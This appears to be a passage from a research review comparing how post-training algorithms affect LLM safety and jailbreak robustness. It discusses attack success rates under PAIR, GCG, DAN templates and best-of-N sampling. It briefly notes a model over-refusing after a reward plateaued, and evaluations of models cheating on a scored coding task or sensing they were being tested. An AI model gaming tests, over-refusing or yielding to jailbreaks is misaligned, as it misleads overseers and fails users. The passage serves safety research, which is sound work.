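Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, matched the preference data much more closely. They trained copies of one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. All four used the same general preference data and the same safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which one response to each prompt was safe and the other unsafe.

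The researchers also tested a method that changes no weights. The SFT model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and PPO's reward model picked the best. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. Only the test prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF column came from the same source as the training data.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
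| SFT, no safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 SFT answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The SFT model can't be used as a baseline for the algorithm's effect because it was trained only on general instructions. The drop from 91.3% to 2.4% is the joint effect of DPO and about 10,800 safety examples, the same confounding as in the worked example. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that the set-up isolates the effect of adding safety preference data during alignment.

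The comparison among the four preference methods is more informative. DPO beat PPO by 6.9 points on the 700 BeaverTails prompts, with an estimated error of about 4 points from chance variation in the prompts. The two were level on the 1,000 DataAdvisor prompts, but PPO did slightly better there, with 0.4% against 2.6%, when the researchers made the models' answers less random. Neither PPO nor DPO was consistently better in these figures, but both did far better than ORPO on unfamiliar prompts.

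Even this order doesn't hold for another base model, Qwen2, which gave harmful answers to 16.9% of the BeaverTails prompts after KTO training and 42.4% after DPO training. The researchers didn't report a PPO result for Qwen2.

These tests contain harmful requests without added jailbreaks, so they measure how well each method teaches a model to refuse new requests. A method that does well on them may still leave a model weak against optimised attacks, like the small DPO model that Meade and colleagues trained.

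### Learning from the model's own answers

During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so the reward can penalise the harmful ones that the model tends to give. If training makes one kind of harmful answer rare and another becomes more common, the reward can penalise the second kind too. SFT and DPO usually use fixed datasets, which stay the same even when the model's harmful answers change.

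Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They first gave the model a short round of SFT on reasoning about harmful requests. They then trained separate copies of that checkpoint with each algorithm, using the same 2,000 prompts and about the same amount of compute. They repeated the comparison for five prompt mixtures, with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts.

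The copies shared prompts but not responses. For SFT, the researchers collected eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For DPO, they ranked eight answers by reward and formed four pairs. The DPO loss also included an SFT term on the chosen answer. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers of its own to each prompt, and an automated moderation system scored those to harmful prompts. The reward was

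1, if the highest harm score was below 0.1

1 − the highest harm score, otherwise.

A separate reward model scored answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. These scores are themselves safety data, and ordinary SFT did not use them.

Averaged over four attacks, the model trained with reinforcement learning best balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless prompts. The PAIR attack uses another language model to rewrite a request until it succeeds. With the even mixture, PAIR's attack success rate was 5.6% after reinforcement learning and 27.0% after supervised fine-tuning, counting only answers that followed properly completed reasoning.

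GCG often disrupted the reasoning, so the total ASR combines responses with complete and broken reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning completed its reasoning 68.7% of the time, and it resisted 92.8% of attacks when it did and 83.8% when it didn't. The SFT model completed its reasoning 91.9% of the time, and it resisted 82.7% of attacks when it did and 78.9% when it didn't.

Reinforcement learning: 1 − (0.687 × 0.928 + 0.313 × 0.838) = 10%

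SFT: 1 − (0.919 × 0.827 + 0.081 × 0.789) = 18%

The gap is therefore about 21 points under PAIR and 8 under GCG. The benchmark has 400 harmful requests, so each difference would have an error of about 5 points from chance variation in the requests.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning but no reasoning. It was more robust than the SFT model under PAIR but less robust under GCG. They had aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning, because attacking the final answer would have taken too much computation. A reasoning model could therefore begin with a harmful answer and still give a safe one afterwards, while a model without reasoning had no chance to correct itself. So the ranking of the SFT and reinforcement learning models depended on the answer format and the attack, as well as on the algorithm.

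Reinforcement learning can also exploit a weakness in the reward. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly levelled off, the answers became short, and the model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward prevented this, so the algorithm's success depended on the data used with it.

A model also has to produce some safe answers before the reward can reinforce them. Kim and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 1% of the time. The chance of at least one refusal in eight independent attempts is

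1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%.

In the other 92.3% of cases, all eight answers would be equally harmful, so GRPO would have no difference in reward to learn from, while an SFT example of a refusal would still train the model. This may be why reinforcement learning led to better results after light initial SFT, which left the model's answers more varied, than after heavier SFT.

The study by Janiak and colleagues gives less support to training on the model's own answers, as PPO does. DPO doesn't do this, yet it did as well as PPO or better on most of their tests. PPO did far better than choosing the best of 16 SFT answers, although both used the same reward model. Selecting answers with the reward model was therefore not enough, and the language model had to change what it wrote.

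### Keeping existing safety through later training

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training algorithms by fine-tuning chat models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks. Developers had already trained these models for safety, and fine-tuning on such tasks can weaken a model's refusals. The study therefore measures how well each algorithm preserves safety, and provides little evidence about how well each one teaches it.

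The researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They tested SFT, DPO, ORPO, conditional fine-tuning, SFT with a KL penalty, and inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts include explicit instructions to misbehave so that the model associates bad behaviour with those instructions.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that all six methods gave similar ASRs with 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens but diverged at 200,000 to 400,000. At those larger budgets, models trained with SFT and DPO became more vulnerable, and ORPO had the lowest ASR. The table gives ASRs on five jailbreak templates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over all training budgets, with 95% intervals.

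| Method | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
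| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |

On mathematics, ORPO beat SFT by 1.7 points and DPO by 2.3. If the errors are independent, each difference has an error of about 1.6 points, so the advantage over SFT is barely distinguishable from zero. On the other tasks, ORPO's advantage over SFT was less than 1 point, with an error of about 2.5. These averages include the small budgets, so they may hide larger differences later in training, but they don't support a general ranking of the algorithms.

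They also conflict with the paper's claim that SFT and DPO are the most vulnerable methods and that methods which constrain learning do better. On mathematics, all the constraining methods except ORPO had higher average ASRs than SFT and DPO. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its safe starting point, had the highest average.

ORPO may have preserved safety partly by teaching the task less well. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, the model trained with ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. It would be fairer to compare the ASRs of checkpoints with equal task scores. Only ORPO and DPO used unsafe rejected responses, which could also explain an advantage over SFT.

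The researchers suggest that ORPO's SFT term stabilises the model while the preference term separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Janiak and colleagues attribute ORPO's poor results to the same SFT term. Both explanations could be right if ORPO tends to change a model less than DPO does. That would help a model that starts out safe, as in the task-training experiments, but hinder one that hasn't yet learned to refuse. Janiak and colleagues did find that ORPO kept the conciseness of answers closest to that of the original model. But ORPO greatly changed the ASRs of the base models trained by Nguyen and colleagues, which had no safety training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

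### Tuning, software and model size

Comparing two algorithms on identical data can still be unfair if one has better settings. The clearest example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The table gives the rates in millionths.

| Study | SFT | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 | ORPO 10 | – |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 20 | DPO and ORPO 20 | – |
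| Kim and colleagues | 300 | DPO 300 | 1 |
| Janiak and colleagues | – | DPO and KTO 1, ORPO 8 | PPO 10 |

Using the same learning rate for every algorithm may leave one badly tuned, but using different rates is fair only if the researchers searched equally hard for a good rate for each algorithm. Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's KL penalty, because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far from its starting point. They don't report a similar search for ORPO.

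Unequal tuning could account for part of the SFT result in Kim and colleagues' study. They tried to improve SFT by keeping the eight highest-reward answers out of 16, and separately by using other harmful prompts and training for twice as long. Neither made SFT perform well. They concluded that its performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of computation.

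They report learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for these tests. For the initial SFT they had deliberately used a lower rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, citing earlier evidence that low rates help a model generalise rather than memorise. They also describe the SFT models in the comparison as prone to overfitting. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or lower might have made those models more robust, so the 21-point gap under PAIR may overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning.

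An algorithm that gets more search than another tends to look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a researcher reports the best of five runs for a new method but a single run for SFT. The new method's reported ASR will be about 2.3 points lower on average (1.16 standard deviations), which is larger than ORPO's advantage over SFT on mathematics in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

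Software can also cause differences, as with the averaging problem in SFT. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built a single codebase for 51 training algorithms, so that most of them differ only in their loss functions. Li compared eight of them across models from 0.5B to 7B parameters, and 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B. The study measured mathematics and general reasoning, not safety, so it can't show which algorithm makes models most resistant to jailbreaks, but it does show how easily such rankings can change.

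Among models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking of the algorithms reversed with model size. SimPO is a version of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for response length.

| Algorithm | GSM8K score, 1.5B model | GSM8K score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

If jailbreak resistance behaves similarly, a result from 1.3B models such as the Sheared-LLaMA pair may not hold at 7B. But Li trained all the weights of the 1.5B models and used LoRA for the 7B ones, so the training method changed along with the size. A test at 3B found that LoRA had little effect, which makes size the more likely cause. However, Li did not train all the weights of a 7B model, so LoRA could still matter at that size. Part of the reversal also came from how reliably the models put their answers in the required format.

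Every algorithm used a learning rate of 1e-6, which may have been too low for SFT, since it improved on the 7B starting model by only 0.6 points. The training data also differed, because SFT learned from reference solutions while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts.

None of the 20 versions of DPO was significantly better than the original. Li concludes that changes to the loss function matter little, but the test was too weak to establish this. ORPO's average over five runs was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, yet the difference was not significant under the strict threshold needed for so many comparisons. Li used published default settings for each version, so tuning could also change their ranking.

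Li also found that many of the repeated runs weren't independent. Part of the training software ignored the training seed and always presented the examples in the same order, which made runs with different seeds identical. After Li fixed the fault, DPO's scores at 3B had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over two runs. A researcher who reports no variation between seeds should check that changing the seed changes the training run.

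### How an algorithm could change robustness

Preference training may make refusals harder to overturn by contrasting them with harmful answers. Suppose two models refuse a direct request 99% and 99.99% of the time. On an ordinary test they look almost the same. The log-odds of refusing, log(p / (1 − p)), are 4.6 for one and 9.2 for the other. If an attack lowers both by 6, the chance of a harmful answer becomes

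σ(6 − 4.6) = 80% for the model that refused 99% of the time

σ(6 − 9.2) = 4% for the model that refused 99.99% of the time.

SFT does little to raise the probability of a refusal from 99% to 99.99%, because the loss is already close to zero. With β = 0.1, DPO can keep widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer until it is large. This could explain why preference-trained models sometimes resist attacks that break SFT models with similar scores on direct requests.

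But DPO doesn't necessarily use its signal to strengthen the refusal. Zhao and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argue from the loss function's gradient that DPO is poorly suited to learning refusals. Write ∇ for the gradient and m for Δ(y_c) − Δ(y_r), the gap that DPO tries to widen. SFT on a refusal follows

∇ log π(y_c | x),

while DPO follows

β × (1 − σ(β × m)) × (∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)).

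SFT always trains the model to make the refusal more likely. DPO also trains it to make the harmful answer less likely, and with β = 0.1 its training signal is close to zero by the time m reaches 40, even if the refusal has become no more likely.

Such a gap is easy to reach when harmful answers are long. Lowering the log-probability of a 300-token answer by 40 takes an average drop of only 0.13 per token, which makes each token about 12% less likely. That exact answer becomes e^40 times less likely, but a different wording of the same harmful advice may not. If an attack gets the model to start complying, a 12% change per token would do little to stop it from continuing. Versions of DPO that divide log-probabilities by response length, such as the one in Tülu 3, reduce this problem.

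Adding an SFT term may help, since it keeps pushing the model towards the refusal after DPO's own signal fades, but the evidence is mixed. ORPO, which has such a term, did slightly better than DPO in the mathematics experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues but much worse in the LLaMA-7B experiment by Janiak and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also used a DPO loss with an SFT term, and their DPO model still did worse than reinforcement learning, though the DPO learning rate may have been too high.

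Nguyen and colleagues looked for the algorithm's effect inside their models by measuring the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Yet ORPO made models much more robust on WildJailbreak than either kind of SFT did, so models with similar refusal directions can differ in how well they resist jailbreaks.

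In Llama, they also found one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, that worked against refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO, and the models' ASRs fell in the same order. The researchers suggest that the head's weaker effect may explain the lower ASRs. When they altered the head's activity in the SFT model to test its role, the model began to repeat itself and they couldn't measure the ASR reliably. In Qwen, attention heads had little effect on refusal under any method, but ORPO still lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak by 16.5 points, so the explanation can't apply to all three models.

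## Comparing successive checkpoints of one model

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages of one model leaves fewer unknowns than comparing models from different developers, because the checkpoints share a base model, the order of the stages is public, and the data often is too.

Comparing checkpoints that share a base model removes a large source of variation. Chang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts jailbroke them. The correlation was 0.984 for two post-trained copies of one pretrained model and 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

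But each stage still changes several things at once. Suppose a developer runs SFT on dataset D₁ and then DPO on dataset D₂. Comparing the two checkpoints gives

Y(SFT on D₁) − Y(SFT on D₁, then DPO on D₂).

This difference combines the switch to DPO, the new data and the additional training. It also depends on the weights that SFT produced, since DPO starts from them. Estimating the effect of DPO would take another checkpoint, which continues with SFT on the chosen responses in D₂:

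Y(SFT on D₁, then SFT on D₂) − Y(SFT on D₁, then DPO on D₂).

OLMo 3 includes a checkpoint of this kind, described earlier, but uses it to compare capabilities rather than safety. Even in this comparison, only DPO trains on the rejected responses.

### Tülu 3 became easier to jailbreak after SFT

Lambert and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints on six safety benchmarks, using the WildGuard classifier to decide whether each response was a refusal. Each score is the percentage of prompts that the model handled correctly. XSTest and WildJailbreakTest include harmless prompts, which the model should answer. The final checkpoint is the one after RLVR.

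| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (direct requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now (DAN) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
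| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The average for the 405B model fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RLVR.

The DAN test accounts for about half of the net fall between SFT and DPO at 8B, and about three-quarters at 70B. It has 300 prompts, so chance variation in the prompts could explain a drop of roughly 6 points, far less than the 18.6-point drop at 8B. The further 7.7-point drop after RLVR is borderline.

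The DAN prompts wrap HarmBench requests in jailbreak templates, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the templates help an attacker. At 8B, the gap grew from 10.1 points after SFT to 24.7 after DPO and 32.7 after RLVR. A general weakening of refusals could have widened the gap after DPO, without any particular damage to jailbreak resistance. In log-odds, the fall from 98.4% to 94.4% on direct requests is 1.3, and the fall from 88.3% to 69.7% on DAN is 1.2. At 70B the falls are 0.6 and 1.9, which suggests a more specific weakness to the templates, but the figure for direct requests is imprecise because it reflects a change from about four failures to seven.

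The XSTest score rose instead, by 2.0 points at 8B and 3.8 at 70B after DPO. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are harmless, so a model that refuses less often can score higher on this test and lower on the others. The combined score doesn't show whether the gain came from the harmless prompts. The other increases are negligible; HarmBench rose by 0.3 points at 8B after RLVR, which is one prompt out of 321.

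### Why the fall does not show that DPO harms safety

Most of the safety training in Tülu 3 happened during SFT, and leaving the safety datasets out of that stage lowered the average to 74.7. With those datasets included, the SFT checkpoints scored above 95 on three of the six tests, so later training could lower those scores much more than it could raise them.

The preference data had other purposes. In the 8B mix, 96,212 of the 271,409 pairs (35%) came from three sources meant to teach precise instruction-following, and the judge that rated most of the responses had no criterion for harmlessness. A DAN prompt is a set of instructions about how to behave, so a model that follows instructions more exactly might be more likely to obey it. Persona IF, one of the three sources, can't be essential to the effect, because the 70B mix didn't include it and the 70B model's DAN score fell even more.

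The way Lambert and colleagues chose the preference mix also gave safety little weight. They looked for the highest average over their development benchmarks, along with good results on the skills they were targeting. Safety is one of 12 scores in that average. At 8B, the changes between SFT and DPO contributed

Safety: (87.2 − 93.1) / 12 = −0.5 points

AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality: (33.5 − 12.4) / 12 = +1.8 points.

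A mix could therefore lose a lot of safety and still be chosen. Lambert and colleagues tried one mix with added preference pairs from CoCoNot, and it averaged 61.17 overall, compared with 62.27 for the best mix. CoCoNot is not listed as a separate source in either final mix.

RLVR had no safety reward either. Lambert and colleagues tested the model at regular intervals during this stage and chose the final 8B checkpoint for its scores in mathematics and instruction-following. An earlier or later checkpoint might have had a different safety score. The 70B model moved very little from its starting point during RLVR, as measured by KL divergence, and its safety average fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 at 8B. This fits the idea that safety declines as a model moves away from its starting point, but the 405B model's safety average rose by 1.2 points, which doesn't fit.

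Choosing the best SFT run adds a smaller bias. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B model with three seeds and kept the run with the highest overall average, 72.6. The other two averaged 71.8 and 70.0. If luck contributed to the top score, the DPO checkpoint would tend to score lower even if DPO had no effect. The three runs differ by up to 2.6 points, while DPO raised the overall average by 3.6.

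A late DPO stage can also improve safety, as it did in the Egida experiments, which used pairs built from jailbreaks.

### DPO after a weaker SFT stage

Robustness improved from SFT to DPO in a comparison that started from a much less safe model. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) trained a public SFT checkpoint with DPO on a public preference dataset. They tested both checkpoints on HarmBench and on 100 requests from AdvBench, using direct requests and ten attacks. They also trained a third model with E-DPO, their own version of DPO. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

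| Test | SFT | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, GCG | 59.3% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 35.5% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| HarmBench, average of all 11 tests | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, GCG | 80.0% | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| AdvBench, average of all 11 tests | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |

The SFT checkpoint gave harmful answers to about a third of direct HarmBench requests, so it had plenty of room to improve. The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoints refused more than 98% of the direct requests they were given. This difference in starting points could explain much of why DPO seems to help in one case and hurt in the other.

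The improvement also depends on the benchmark. On AdvBench, the ASR fell under eight of the ten attacks. On HarmBench, it fell under five and rose under the other five, so the average improvement of 2.5 points doesn't show that DPO made the model more robust in general.

The comparison between DPO and E-DPO is better controlled, because both started from the same checkpoint and used the same pairs. In E-DPO, the reference model sees harmful prompts with an added instruction to follow ethical standards, while the trained model sees them unchanged. In the notation used earlier, with x_s for the prompt including this instruction, Δ(y) becomes

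log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x_s).

If the instruction makes the reference model favour the refusal more strongly, the trained model has to favour it more strongly still to reach the same loss. Adding the instruction to harmful prompts lowered the average ASR by a further 5.1 points on HarmBench and 7.5 on AdvBench. But Su and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 to label which prompts were harmful, and those labels are a small amount of additional safety data. Adding the instruction to every prompt requires no labels, but it made safety worse.

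### OLMo 3 by stage

The newer OLMo 3 models follow a similar pattern to Tülu 3. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The table gives the rates they report for the other stages.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
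|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The clearest change is on AILuminate, where the Instruct branch's rate of unsafe answers doubled between SFT and the final model. On SORRY-Bench, the same two checkpoints differ by only about four responses out of 436, which could easily be chance. The final Think model did slightly better than its SFT checkpoint on SORRY-Bench and slightly worse on AILuminate, so we cannot conclude that safety always declines after SFT.

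Latif and colleagues also tested five models from the RL-Zero branch, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model without SFT or DPO. These models share a base and a type of training but learned from different tasks. Their rates of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench were:

| Training tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
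| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

Knowing that a checkpoint comes from the reinforcement-learning stage therefore reveals little about its safety. Depending on the tasks and rewards, results varied by 45 points, from far below the base model's 39.0% to well above it.

The low rate after instruction-following training also weakens the suggestion that such training makes models obey harmful requests. The suggestion could still hold for Tülu 3, because its largest losses were on jailbreak templates rather than direct requests. The judge also counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so a model that answered badly could appear safe.

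### Gemini models trained only with SFT

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The company's interpretability team trained the SFT-only versions on the Gemini data mixture. The production versions had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

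The evaluations covered much more than refusals:

- how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts that looked harmful
- how they handled alignment dilemmas, and whether they seemed aware of being tested
- how often they cheated on a programming task scored by a timing script
- how they responded to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's platform for developers.

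The SFT-only and production models had very similar results across the evaluations. The team concluded, to their surprise, that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warned against extending this claim to other model families and noted that it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

Readers raised several objections in the comments, and one asked what counted as SFT. If a developer gives a model a careful system prompt and then trains another model on its answers, the training is technically SFT, but the behaviour comes from the prompted model. Similarly, if the SFT responses came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, SFT could pass on what that model had learned.

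Another commenter suggested that the company's safety reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case the result would reflect one company's training rather than the limits of the algorithm. The commenter also thought the alignment tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Others asked whether the experiment used the same SFT data and settings as production, and how the pretrained model scored before SFT. Without that score, the result can't show how much of the behaviour comes from SFT and how much from pretraining.

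A production model could also score close to its SFT checkpoint because later training stages had opposite effects that mostly canceled out. In OLMo 3, for example, DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers and reinforcement learning partly reversed the increase.

The evaluations described include no jailbreak attacks, which is their main limitation as evidence about jailbreak resistance. A model can learn from SFT to refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to attack, so later training stages could have made the production models harder to jailbreak.

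Even if SFT causes a behaviour, finding the responsible examples can be difficult. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing responses with an undesirable property from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

### Does the order of the stages matter?

In most recipes, the order of the algorithms and the order of the data change together. The Tülu 3 recipe uses SFT before DPO, and it also uses most of its safety data before most of its instruction-following preferences. The decline in the model's scores could come from the order of the data, regardless of which algorithm came last.

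The ranking of two models can also change from one stage to the next. In the experiment from *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the model whose pretraining ended with safety text refused less often than the other after SFT, but it overtook the other during DPO and refused more often at the end, so a comparison made after SFT would have given the reverse of the final ranking.

Some developers have tried skipping DPO. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on mathematics from both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. Both runs reached the same reward, but the one that began from SFT moved further from its starting point. *Olmo 3* reports a similar test, run for 1,000 steps, in which the DPO checkpoint gave consistently better results, although the developers filtered the training data separately for each starting point. Both tests concern capabilities, but if moving further from the starting point does weaken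 refusals, a developer who skips DPO might lose more safety during RLVR.

The most direct test of training order uses AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with DPO on safety and then on helpfulness, and trained other copies of them in the reverse order. Both sequences used the same two preference datasets, so only the order differed.

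The models used simulated tools to work on 144 tasks, half for training and half for testing. A separate model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most tasks were legitimate requests that carried some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase the dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. A safe agent asks for the amount, while an unsafe one guesses and updates the record.

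Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived the later helpfulness training:

[Safety(safety, then helpfulness) − Safety(helpfulness only)] / [Safety(safety only) − Safety(helpfulness only)].

As an invented example, suppose the safety score is 1.4 after helpfulness training alone, 2.6 after safety training alone and 2.4 after both. The score after both is then (2.4 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4) = 83% of the way from the helpfulness-only score to the safety-only score.

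The actual average was 84%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 90% at one setting of β and 76% to 94% at the other. In the reverse order, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain remained after the later safety training, and both intervals included zero. Safety training therefore had the stronger influence whether it came first or last.

This looks like the opposite of what happened to Tülu 3, and of many earlier findings that further training weakens refusals. Plaut presents the result as a new line of research rather than a contradiction, because safety in these tasks mostly means checking before acting. All four models already had safety training from their developers, yet they scored poorly on these tasks until Plaut trained them further. Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case almost anything would have survived it.

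The same calculation for Tülu 3 would require a model that went through the DPO stage without the safety data in its SFT mix. Testing the effect of training order would also require a version that trained on the safety data last.

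## Measuring robustness so that checkpoints can be compared

Even when two checkpoints differ only in training algorithm, their robustness scores can be misleading. Attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of attempts, the judge, the sampling settings and the test prompts. Any of these can create a false gap between the checkpoints or hide a real one.

### When two ASRs measure the same thing

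Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the chance that a given kind of attack achieves a harmful goal on a given model. They argue that two ASRs can be compared only if the underlying chances are comparable and each ASR accurately measures the chance it estimates. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison meaningful.

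For two checkpoints, this means using

- the same harmful goals
- the same definition of success
- the same number of attempts at each goal
- a judge whose error rates are the same for both.

The goals also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Harmless prompts like those two raise the ASR of a model that correctly answers them.

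Different sets of goals can also give very different results. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) applied the same nine kinds of attack to requests from two public benchmarks. The same model failed to refuse 58.1% of the prompts built from one benchmark and 42.8% of those built from the other.

### How extra attempts can reverse a ranking

Many studies count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. As an invented example, suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success against an SFT model and a 10% chance against a DPO model, whatever the request. With one attempt each, the ASRs are 20% and 10%. Now suppose a researcher allows five independent attempts against the DPO model but only one against the SFT model:

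DPO, five attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%

SFT, one attempt: 20%.

The DPO model now looks twice as easy to jailbreak, although each attempt against it is half as likely to succeed. If both models faced five attempts, the SFT model's attack success rate (ASR) would be 67%.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study with this mistake. It reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, but it sampled 392 responses to each request for its own attack and only one for GCG. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

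Even when both models face the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number. Suppose instead that the SFT model always answers 20% of the requests and never answers the rest. Its ASR stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. The DPO model, which has a 10% chance of answering any request on each attempt, is safer against one attempt but less safe against five. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower ASR on a single attempt had the higher ASR by 15 attempts.

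Sampling settings can produce the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama-2-Chat models at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of a harmful response to a small chance. An algorithm that leaves a model's answers more varied could similarly raise the model's ASR over many attempts.

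A careful comparison therefore reports ASR for several numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a way to estimate it for large numbers without running them all. They fit a curve to how the chance of success varies between requests, and then use

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)ᵃ,

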